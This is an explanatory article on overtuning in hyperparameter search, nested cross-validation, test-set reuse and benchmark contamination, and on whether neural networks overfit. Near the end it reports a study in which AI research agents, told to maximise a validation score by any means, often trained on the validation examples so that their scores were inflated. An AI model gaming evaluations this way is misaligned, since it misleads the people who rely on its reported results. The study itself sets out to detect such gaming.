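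They then compared the two versions on thirteen standard datasets. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one by setting all its distance hyperparameters to the same value, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. It had a lower cross-validation error on 11 of the datasets but a higher test error on 10. On the heart dataset, which has 13 input variables and 170 training examples, it misclassified 22.8% of test examples, against 16.7% for the simple version. It did better on a dataset with 1,300 training examples, with an error of 2.2% against 3.0%. Extra hyperparameters therefore do the most harm when there is little data for choosing them.

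A search that overfits its validation set can choose a model that either underfits or overfits its training set. When Cawley and Talbot used validation sets of only 64 examples, the chosen models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted, depending on which examples the validation set contained. They argue that low variance in the validation score matters at least as much as lack of bias. If every configuration's score is two points too high, the best configuration still has the best score.

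### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't remove the inflation if the same folds are used both to choose the configuration and to report its error. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs by repeating the entire search inside an outer round of cross-validation. With 1,000 examples, 30 configurations and five folds at each level, it works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds of 200 and set one aside.
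2. Run five-fold cross-validation for all 30 configurations on the other 800 examples, training on 640 and validating on 160 each time.
3. Retrain the winning configuration on all 800 examples and measure its error on the 200 set aside.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five errors.
5. To obtain a model for use, run the search once more on all 1,000 examples.

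The five outer rounds may yield five different configurations, so the average estimates the error of the whole training pipeline, including tuning, not that of one configuration. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a finding by Varma and Simon that this estimate is almost unbiased. Any choice made by looking at the labels or scores, including how to prepare the data, has to be made inside the inner search.

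Cawley and Talbot compared this kind of procedure with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with the chosen settings. The shortcut gave a lower error on all thirteen datasets, even though they were tuning only two hyperparameters. The difference was at most 0.32 points on eleven datasets, but it was 0.54 on a thyroid dataset and 1.19 on a breast cancer dataset. On the breast cancer data, the error rates of three classifiers evaluated without the shortcut differed by only 0.22 points.

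The bias may not cancel out even when every classifier is evaluated in the same way. Another shortcut was to tune on the first five training sets and use the median settings for all the others. On the heart data, this reduced the reported error by 1.0 point for kernel ridge regression but by only 0.3 for a Gaussian process classifier. Cawley and Talbot also made the validation scores noisier and found that the shortcut hid the resulting loss of performance. The shortcut therefore favours the tuning procedures that overfit most.

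In the example, nested cross-validation needs 755 training runs before the final search, compared with 150 for a single search with five-fold cross-validation. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that people choosing a classifier can usually do without it. That is reasonable when the inflation is about equal for all the candidates, because their ranking then stays the same. The advice is less helpful to a researcher who wants to measure the error that tuning adds to each model class. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes less computationally demanding methods that estimate the bias from an ordinary search and correct for it.

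### Overtuning, meta-overfitting and test regret

Schneider and colleagues give separate names to the inflated score and the bad choice. Suppose a search tries configurations $c_1, c_2, \dots$ in order. Let $V(c)$ be the validation error of a configuration and $R(c)$ the population error of the model it produces. The incumbent $c^*_t$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error among the first $t$. They define

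$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overtuning} &= R(c^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} R(c^*_s) \\
\text{meta-overfitting} &= R(c^*_t) - V(c^*_t) \\
\text{test regret} &= R(c^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} R(c_s)
\end{aligned}$$

Overtuning compares the current incumbent with the best incumbent so far. Test regret compares the current incumbent with every configuration tried, including those that never became the incumbent. Test regret is therefore always at least as large as overtuning. Meta-overfitting is the inflation of the incumbent's score.

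An invented run of four steps shows how they differ. All the numbers are percentages.

| Step | Validation error | Population error | Incumbent | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.0 | step 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 12.2 | step 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.8 | step 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 12.0 | step 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The gap doubles during the search, but there is no overtuning because each new incumbent predicts better than the last. The search missed the configuration at step 3, which had the lowest population error but an unlucky validation score. If the configuration at step 4 had a population error of 12.6 instead, overtuning would be 0.4, and stopping after step 2 would give a better model.

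To compare different datasets and models, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration:

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{R(c^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} R(c^*_s)}{R(c_1) - \min_{s \le t} R(c^*_s)}$$

In the altered run, this ratio is 0.4/0.8, so the search lost half its gain. A value of 1 means the search lost the whole gain, and a value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one tried.

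### How often tuning loses its gains

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning for seven published collections of tuning runs, estimating population error on separate test sets. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the search lost all its gain or ended with a worse model than it started with.

These percentages leave out runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001 over the first configuration, because the denominator would be zero or close to it. About 38.5% of all runs were excluded this way, so the 10% is about 6% of all runs. But the excluded runs include any in which every later incumbent had a worse test score than the first configuration. The share of all runs that ended worse than they began could therefore be well above 6%, and the published percentages aren't enough to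 calculate it.

Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. One collection of small networks for regression showed almost none. In two others, more than half the runs had some, and more than 15% lost all their gain from tuning. The pooled figure therefore depends on how many runs each collection contributed. Measured overtuning is probably a little too high, because it is measured against the lowest of several noisy test errors, which tends to be too low by chance, just as the lowest validation error does.

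Serious harm is also uncommon in newer results. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test regret fell together over searches of 200 configurations, and none of the search methods overfitted enough to need early stopping.

### Networks, boosted trees and a linear model

Neural networks overtuned more than boosted trees in two of the collections, the benchmarks of Grinsztajn and coauthors (about 400 random configurations per run) and McElfresh and coauthors (about 29). In the first, perceptrons and residual networks overtuned most, especially on classification. In a third collection, CatBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, was among the models most prone to overtuning, along with two kinds of network.

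The most controlled evidence comes from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). The study tuned four models on samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from ten datasets with two categories each, using three performance metrics and four ways of splitting the data. It ran every combination ten times, for a total of 14,400 runs. Each run tried 500 random configurations, and the study measured the results on a separate set of 5,000 examples.

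Schneider and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to these runs to predict whether a search shows any overtuning. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The regression's coefficients are differences in log odds, so a coefficient $b$ corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^b$. For CatBoost, $b = 1.61$, so its odds of overtuning were about five times those of the elastic net, a regularised linear model.

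| Model | Odds ratio for any overtuning | Relative overtuning when present, as a multiple | Extra meta-overfitting | Extra test regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| XGBoost | 3.8 | 8.8 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| CatBoost | 5.0 | 14.8 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

With 500 examples, accuracy as the metric and a single validation split, the regression implies that the probability of overtuning by the end of a search on a typical dataset is about 34% for the elastic net, 64% for the perceptron, 67% for XGBoost and 72% for CatBoost. The odds ratio of 5 between CatBoost and the elastic net therefore corresponds to about twice the probability of overtuning.

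Boosted trees look worse than the perceptron by the measures of overtuning, but the perceptron has the largest test regret. Relative overtuning divides by the gain from tuning, so a model that gains little can score high after losing very little accuracy. Test regret is how much better the best configuration tried would have been than the selected one, and the perceptron's was about 0.008 higher than XGBoost's. The results show that all three flexible models suffer more from tuning than the linear one, but they do not support a general claim that networks suffer more than boosted trees.

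More data helped every model on average. The odds of overtuning were 24% lower with 1,000 examples than with 500, and 47% lower with 5,000 than with 500. Compared with tuning for accuracy, tuning for the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the model ranks a random example of one category above a random example of the other) doubled the odds, and tuning for log loss (cross-entropy) raised them by 25%. But when overtuning occurred, its relative size was 20% smaller for the area under the curve and 54% smaller for log loss than for accuracy. One likely reason is that accuracy on 100 validation examples can take only 101 values, so the incumbent changes less often, but each change is larger.

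The odds also rose with the length of the search, up to about 380 configurations, and then levelled off. The small standard errors understate the uncertainty in all these ratios, because the regression uses many points from each run and there are only ten datasets. The regression also assumes that each factor has the same effect on all the models.

### What reduces the damage

A search that tries only one configuration cannot overtune, so a remedy for overtuning has to be judged by the final model's error as well as by how much overtuning it prevents. Schneider and colleagues give the example of one procedure that tries a single configuration, with an error of 0.35, and another that tries ten, reaches an error of 0.20 along the way and ends at 0.22. The second procedure overtunes, but its final error is much lower.

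| Change | Compared with | Odds ratio for overtuning | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | one fixed 80/20 split | 0.75 | test regret 0.006 lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | one fixed 80/20 split | 0.62 | test regret 0.007 lower |
| New random split for every configuration | one fixed 80/20 split, area under the curve | 0.77 | test regret 0.006 lower |
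| Early stopping of the search | full search with five-fold cross-validation, area under the curve | 0.58 | better about as often as worse |

Repeated cross-validation reduces the noise in each validation score, which reduces both the inflation and the number of bad choices. It needs 25 training runs per configuration instead of one. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation gives about four-fifths of the reduction in test regret with five runs, so the repeats are worthwhile mainly when data is scarce and training takes little compute.

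Reshuffling the split for each configuration takes no extra computation to speak of. With a fixed split, similar configurations tend to have similar errors in their validation scores, so a whole region of good settings can score badly. With a new split each time, at least one configuration in that region is likely to get a score that is accurate or too favorable. Nagler and colleagues found that a single reshuffled split often produced a final model about as good as the one from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs.

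As the inflation formula predicts, reshuffling also makes the winner's score less trustworthy, because it lowers the correlation between the errors. In the setting shown in the table, it raised meta-overfitting by 0.055 while lowering test regret. Anyone who reshuffles therefore needs separate data to report the final error. The benefit is not general. Across all the metrics and splitting methods, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% and left test regret almost unchanged. It usually made results worse for log loss on small samples.

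Stopping the search early is different from stopping training early. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that ends the search when the largest improvement that still seems plausible is smaller than the noise in the cross-validation error. They applied it to a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next configuration. The rule reduced overtuning, but some searches stopped before they reached a good configuration, so the final model was worse than that of the full search nearly as often as it was better. The rule is useful for saving computation, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve predictions.

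### Unequal tuning budgets

If a researcher tries 500 configurations of one model class and 10 of another, the first class has more chances to find good settings and to get a lucky score. Suppose every configuration of both classes has a true accuracy of 90%, and the researcher reports each class's best validation score on 1,000 examples. According to the earlier table, the first class will appear about 1.4 points better if the configurations' errors are independent and 0.6 points better if their correlation is 0.8. Measuring the two selected configurations on new data removes this false advantage.

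New data can't make up for a search that was too short to find good settings. Koster and Sigrist (2026) found in *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* that boosted trees typically need more than 100 trials for accurate tuning, and that default settings or a small grid often give very inaccurate models. Comparing thoroughly tuned networks with boosted trees at default settings will therefore favour the networks, just as settings tuned only on a small language model favoured small models.

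Current benchmarks still tune some model classes more than others. *LakeMLB* (2026) uses the same grid search for tree-based models and ordinary neural networks for tables, but mostly keeps the official default settings for pretrained models and for methods that transfer knowledge from other tables. The paper's reasons are that a full search would take a lot of computation and usually bring little improvement. That may be sensible for a user with limited computing power, but a difference in performance between the two groups could come from the tuning as well as the models.

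Giving two model classes the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because one class may have more hyperparameters to set or take much longer to train. Unequal budgets also distort comparisons of overtuning. A model run only at its defaults has no overtuning by definition, so a heavily tuned model will look more prone to it, even if tuning greatly improved its predictions.

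## What happens when a test set is used again and again

Testing a tuned model on new data removes the inflation in its score, but researchers seldom have new data. They compare models on public benchmarks, and thousands of papers may use the same test examples over ten years. Many researchers also tune on those examples. As Fregonara and colleagues document, the official example code for training image classifiers in the popular PyTorch library tests the model after every epoch on the same images used for the final score, then keeps the best version. Most of this testing and tuning has involved neural networks, so part of their lead on old benchmarks could come from fitting the test sets.

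### How scores leak information

Suppose someone fixes $k$ models before looking at a test set of $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $k$ test errors lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the model's population error. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. A test set can therefore score a huge number of models if nobody uses the scores to design the next one.

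Researchers do use earlier test scores to decide what to test next, and the formula for models fixed in advance then no longer applies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, studied the case where each question put to a dataset may depend on the earlier answers. In the worst case, ordinary test scores stay reliable only for a number of questions roughly proportional to the test set size $n$, instead of the exponential number possible when the questions are fixed in advance.

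Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an attack that involves no machine learning. A competition has two categories and hidden labels, and it reports the accuracy of each submission:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of those lists on each example.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 lists, the best single list would score about 52.6% by luck, but the vote would score about 61%. The vote's accuracy on any other examples is 50%. Its inflation grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ from picking the best score.

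Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Few submissions can do so, which limits what the participant learns. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) apply the bit counting used in compression bounds to what a researcher learns from the test set. If all of that information fits into $b$ bits, the formula above holds with $k = 2^b$.

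Real participants may not behave like attackers. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a competition on judging photographs and found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested existing models on new images for two of the most heavily reused benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is the set of small colour photographs in ten categories that Zhang and colleagues used in their random-label experiments. Recht's group collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources, following the original instructions for choosing and labelling them.

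Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than the sampling error of about one point. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the old images corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If years of tuning had improved results only on the old test images, the later models should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones.

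Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the errors on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the population errors for the two sources of images. They attribute most of the drop to the middle term, because the new images were harder to classify.

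The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence for this than they look, because models with little error left have few points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 network lost the fewest points, but its error nearly tripled:

| CIFAR-10 model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Error multiplied by | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}$(accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
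| An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| A 110-layer residual network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| The best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |

The last column uses a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, then

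$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2+1}}$$

If the new images are harder but equally varied, this quantity falls by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, the fall is nearly the same for all of them, which supports the explanation that the new images are harder. On ImageNet, the fall is 0.31 for AlexNet, one of the earliest networks tested, and 0.36 for the most accurate model. This difference could mean that later models overfit slightly more to the test set, or just that the new images vary more in difficulty.

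The group also showed that accuracy is sensitive to the choice of images. Paid workers had marked which candidate images showed a given object. When the group chose the images that workers selected most often, average ImageNet accuracy was 2.1 points above its level on the original test set. When it matched the selection rates of the original images as closely as it could, average accuracy was 11.8 points below that level, although all the images had correct labels.

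In 2020, Engstrom and coauthors traced most of the 11.8 points to noise in that matching. Each selection rate came from a small number of workers, and the candidates were on average less clear than the original images, so a candidate's high measured rate was more likely to be due to luck. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points remained unexplained, which leaves little for adaptivity to explain.

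### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, usually avoids the problem of harder images by splitting each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. A submission that has overfitted the public part should do worse on the private part.

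Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting, and some of its contests are striking examples. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's history, charts the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle tasks, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. However, examples picked for their large gaps don't show how common overfitting is.

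*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs and colleagues, covers 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two points of zero and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split between public and private examples was not properly random. The other four had very little test data. One had only 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private examples, and one used brain recordings from only seven people.

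The best submissions have had the most chance to adapt to the test set, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top tenth separately. They calculated how large a gap would arise by chance if each submission's mistakes fell at random into the two parts. Large gaps occurred more often than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, but the excess was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the excess may have other causes, because similar submissions tend to have similar gaps and a large test set makes even a tiny difference statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

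They did not use changes in rank as evidence. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a new test set changes their ranking even if nobody has overfitted. The Higgs team's fall in rank is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than the team's own description of how it tuned its model.

The small effect has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Researchers who adopt a change only when it clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Recht and colleagues saw among their convolutional networks, which leaves less room for one model to beat the others by chance.

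### Language models that have seen the questions

With language models the risk is more direct, because their training text may contain the test questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a public set of school-level problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time lost little. Several families of models did worse at almost every size, so the drop seems to have depended more on how a developer trained its models than on how many parameters they had. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation.

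In 2025, Singh and coauthors reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between two models' answers. Developers could publish only their best result, and this selection inflates a score even if no model has seen the questions.

### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

Unlike these studies, Fregonara and colleagues controlled the amount of tuning on the test set. They used eight neural networks on each of five datasets, with 30 runs for every network. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from the same pool of examples and trained the network with 30 random configurations. They then chose one configuration by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and measured the gain from test tuning as the difference between the two configurations' test accuracies.

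| Dataset | Task | Test examples per run | Gain, in points | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC | Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| MNIST-1D | Classify simplified digits | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
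| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

The gains were much smaller on the largest test set than on the smallest, as we would expect if they came from luck. On CIFAR-10, both rules led to the same configuration in nearly half the runs. The gain also disappeared on the 2,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected, where the configurations chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% and those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16%.

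Tuning every network on the test set left the average rankings unchanged on three datasets. On each of the other two, it swapped two adjacent networks whose results were too close to separate. But when only one network at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 moved above a rival. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

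These stable rankings are averages over 30 runs, but a published leaderboard often uses only one. Within a single run, tuning on the test set changed the order of between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks, on average. More pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2, changed order from one run to another when tuning used only validation data.

All eight networks tested on MNIST-1D were multilayer perceptrons, so their sizes can be compared. The smallest, with 1,285 parameters, gained 1.28 points from test tuning. The largest, with 195,910, gained 0.72, the least of any. The four smaller networks gained 1.32 points on average and the four larger ones 0.94. Larger networks therefore did not benefit more, although one dataset is not enough to show that they benefit less.

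Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because even the smallest network reached 100% when the group trained it directly on the test examples. Tuning on the test set only chooses among 30 networks that never trained on those examples, so the extra parameters are never fitted to them.

Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small because, for 35 of the 40 networks, it was below the standard deviation between runs. This comparison understates the problem, because random variation can raise or lower a run's score, while tuning on the test set never lowers it. For RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, the inflation on RTE was 1.26 points and the standard deviation was 1.88. Averaging 30 runs reduces the random part to a standard error of about $1.88/\sqrt{30} = 0.34$ points but leaves the bias at 1.26, almost four times as large.

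| | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.88 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| Average of 30 runs | 0.34 | 1.26 | 1.31 |

The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared random error. The bias adds a fifth to the error of a single run, but it accounts for nearly all of the error in the average. A researcher who repeats an experiment many times would therefore report the inflated figure with more confidence. Because the 30 runs share a pool of examples, the standard error of 0.34 is probably somewhat too low, but correcting it would not remove the bias.

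The experiment also does not test the worst case Dwork and colleagues described. The configurations came from random search, which ignores earlier scores, so the gains reflect lucky selection rather than gradual adaptation to the test set. A search that used earlier scores to choose new configurations might inflate scores more.

### Compressing what a research agent has learned

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied an adaptive search with AI agents as the researchers. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus repeatedly changed a training program, using the validation score to decide what to try next. The eight tasks included classifying photographs, modelling text and predicting income from census data. Whenever the score improved, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, giving details such as the type of network, the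 optimiser and the learning rate. A third agent then had to train a model using only this summary and the training data.

The third agent's model came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The note mattered, because agents given an empty one only matched the first agent's starting point. For one language model, notes of 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply with eight.

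A short note can carry only a little information about particular validation examples, but even 32 tokens make the formal guarantee weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound allows the validation and population errors of the third agent's model to differ by about 20 percentage points. The bound also does not cover the first agent's model.

The other experiment gives a tighter guarantee. The first agent now received one bit after each attempt, which told it only whether the model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as with full scores on all eight tasks, or slightly better. After the $j$th improvement within $T$ attempts, the agent has seen one of at most $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible sequences of answers, because the first attempt always counts as an improvement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation error of every best-so-far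 model is then within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of its population error, where the $\delta_j$ add up to at most $\delta$. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements and set $\delta = 0.05$, split equally. For $n = 5{,}000$, the margin is 2.4 points either side at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million possible sequences. A sharper formula for classification reduces the 4.7 to 2.5 at an accuracy of 94%. The gaps they measured between validation data and a further set of held-out data were at most 1.9 points.

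They then tried to make the method fail. They told agents to maximise the validation score by any means, let them read the validation examples and, on some tasks, made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data, usually because the agent had trained on the validation examples. None of these 38 gains remained after compression, even with 128 tokens. The test also raised a false alarm in 6 of the other 64 cases.

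This shows that compression catches gross cheating. It would miss inflation of the size that Fregonara and colleagues found, because a model with 94% accuracy passes if the reproduction reaches about 89.5%. The agents' background knowledge also complicates the result. A few tokens can name a good recipe for CIFAR-10 partly because the language model was trained on papers whose methods were tuned on those same test images. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised validation data would bypass their limits, and suggest repeating the experiments on datasets newer than the model.

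### What stable rankings show about model classes

Neural networks' lead over older methods did not shrink on new test images, as it should have if it came from years of tuning on the same test sets. On CIFAR-10, the best network beat random features, the best older method that Recht and colleagues tested, by 12.8 points on the old images and 22.4 on the new ones. On ImageNet, the lead over an older method based on hand-designed image features was 47.8 points on the old images and 48.1 on the new ones. The networks really are better at these tasks, although Recht and colleagues wrote their own versions of the older methods, and their version of the ImageNet method scored well below its published accuracy.

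A stable ranking is much weaker evidence about whether networks are prone to overfit their training data, because it compares finished models with each other and does not measure their excess error. If every network in the ranking had two percentage points of avoidable error from training too long, they would keep their order on a new test set and still be far ahead of random features.

These studies also do not establish that test tuning inflates the scores of different model classes equally. Fregonara and colleagues tested only neural networks, and Roelofs and colleagues did not separate the Kaggle submissions by model class. If test tuning added 1.3 points to a network's score and 0.3 to that of boosted trees, two equally good models would appear one point apart, and repeating the experiment on the same test set would reproduce the false difference. The overtuning results in the previous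 section give some reason to expect the inflation to differ between classes.

You also cannot detect from a ranking whether every model's score is inflated by the same amount. Recht and colleagues point out that their results do not rule this out, because the new images differ from the old ones in other ways. Detecting it would take a second test set, split at random from the same collection as the first and kept hidden for years. They knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

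## Studies that tested whether neural networks overfit

According to the classical argument, overfitting should do the most harm when someone trains a large network on a small dataset. *Neural Random Forests* (2016), which recasts random forests as networks, repeats the common view that networks' expressive power makes overfitting more likely, especially on small datasets. Three studies tested this by training oversized networks on small samples, and all three found less harm than expected under the classical argument. Boosted trees have usually beaten networks on tabular benchmarks. People who hold the common view often cite these results, but the results alone don't show that networks overfit, because a network can lose to boosted trees for other reasons.

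### Students larger than their teacher

In *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997) created a task whose lowest possible error they knew. They labelled random inputs with a teacher network that had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units, one output and random weights. They then trained student networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on 200, 2,000 or 20,000 of the labelled examples. Every student was at least as large as the teacher and the labels had no noise, so some setting of each student's weights would give zero error. They trained each student for 500,000 updates from ten random starts, without weight decay or early stopping.

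A student network with 10 hidden units has 221 parameters, and one with 50 has 1,101. The average test error was lowest with 30 hidden units for 200 training examples and with 40 for the two larger training sets. *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), a longer account of these experiments, adds that students with 5 to 9 hidden units also did worse when trained on 200 examples.

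None of the student networks reached zero training error. With 2,000 or 20,000 examples, the students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training and the test data. They predicted better because gradient descent had fitted them better, so the smaller students were underfitting. With 200 examples, training error was lowest at 50 hidden units but test error was lowest at 30, so on average the largest students overfit in Mitchell's sense, relative to the 30-unit ones. All the students trained on 200 examples had a large generalisation gap, with training errors of about 0.001 or less and test errors above 0.1. Without a run stopped early for comparison, we can't tell how much of that gap was avoidable.

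Lawrence and colleagues say they would expect the larger students to do worse if the smallest ones had reached zero training error. The advantage of the larger students also shrank when the group compared the best of the ten runs instead of the average. The result therefore applies to networks trained by gradient descent for a limited time. It also provides little evidence about noisy labels, because the group added only a tiny amount of noise, and only to the inputs. Advani and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with label noise as strong as the signal, and the best student after very long training had only about five hidden units.

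The group also trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. The largest network, with 14 hidden units and 18,210 parameters (364 per photograph), had the lowest training and test errors. But the smallest network had 156 parameters per photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how a network with fewer parameters than examples would have performed.

Their last example compares perceptrons with polynomials on 21 noisy points from a sine wave. The polynomial of degree 20 swung wildly between the points, while a perceptron with 50 hidden units and 151 weights stayed close to the curve. With only six points, a perceptron with three hidden units overfitted. The 1996 account also cites Müller and coauthors, who found strong overfitting in networks of up to 256 weights trained on few examples.

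### Seven problems with early stopping

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) extended the test to seven problems: pronouncing English text, two parity puzzles, controlling a robot arm, modelling two sets of sonar readings from a robot, and steering a car from camera images. They used 100 to 1,000 training examples per problem and networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters. They trained most networks well past the point of lowest test error to see how much error early stopping would have avoided.

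The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three problems, the two sonar tasks and the steering task, and the differences were so small that the group needed many runs to confirm them. A network that was slightly too small usually did worse than one that was far too large. Some small networks also overtrained on the pronunciation task, getting considerably worse with further training, so limiting the size of a network does not remove the need for early stopping.

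This tests excess error fairly directly, with smaller networks and earlier epochs as the references. Its main weakness is that, at least on the pronunciation task, the group used a large test set to choose the best epoch for stopping. Someone with 100 examples would have to set some aside for validation and would get a much noisier signal of when to stop. The group also did not vary the noise, although some problems had noisy data and others had none.

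### Local overfitting and the choice of optimiser

A model can overfit in one part of its input range and underfit in another. Caruana and colleagues demonstrated this with a curve that is smooth on the left and wiggly on the right:

$$y = \begin{cases} -\cos(x) + \text{noise} & 0 \le x < \pi \\ \cos(3(x-\pi)) + \text{noise} & \pi \le x \le 2\pi \end{cases}$$

The training data had 5 points in the left half and 15 in the right. A polynomial of degree 6 fitted the left half well but could not fit the right. A polynomial of degree 10 fitted the right half better but overfitted the left. No degree worked well for both halves, because the degree sets the flexibility of the whole curve. Multilayer perceptrons with up to 100 hidden units (301 weights) fitted both halves without significant overfitting when trained by ordinary gradient descent.

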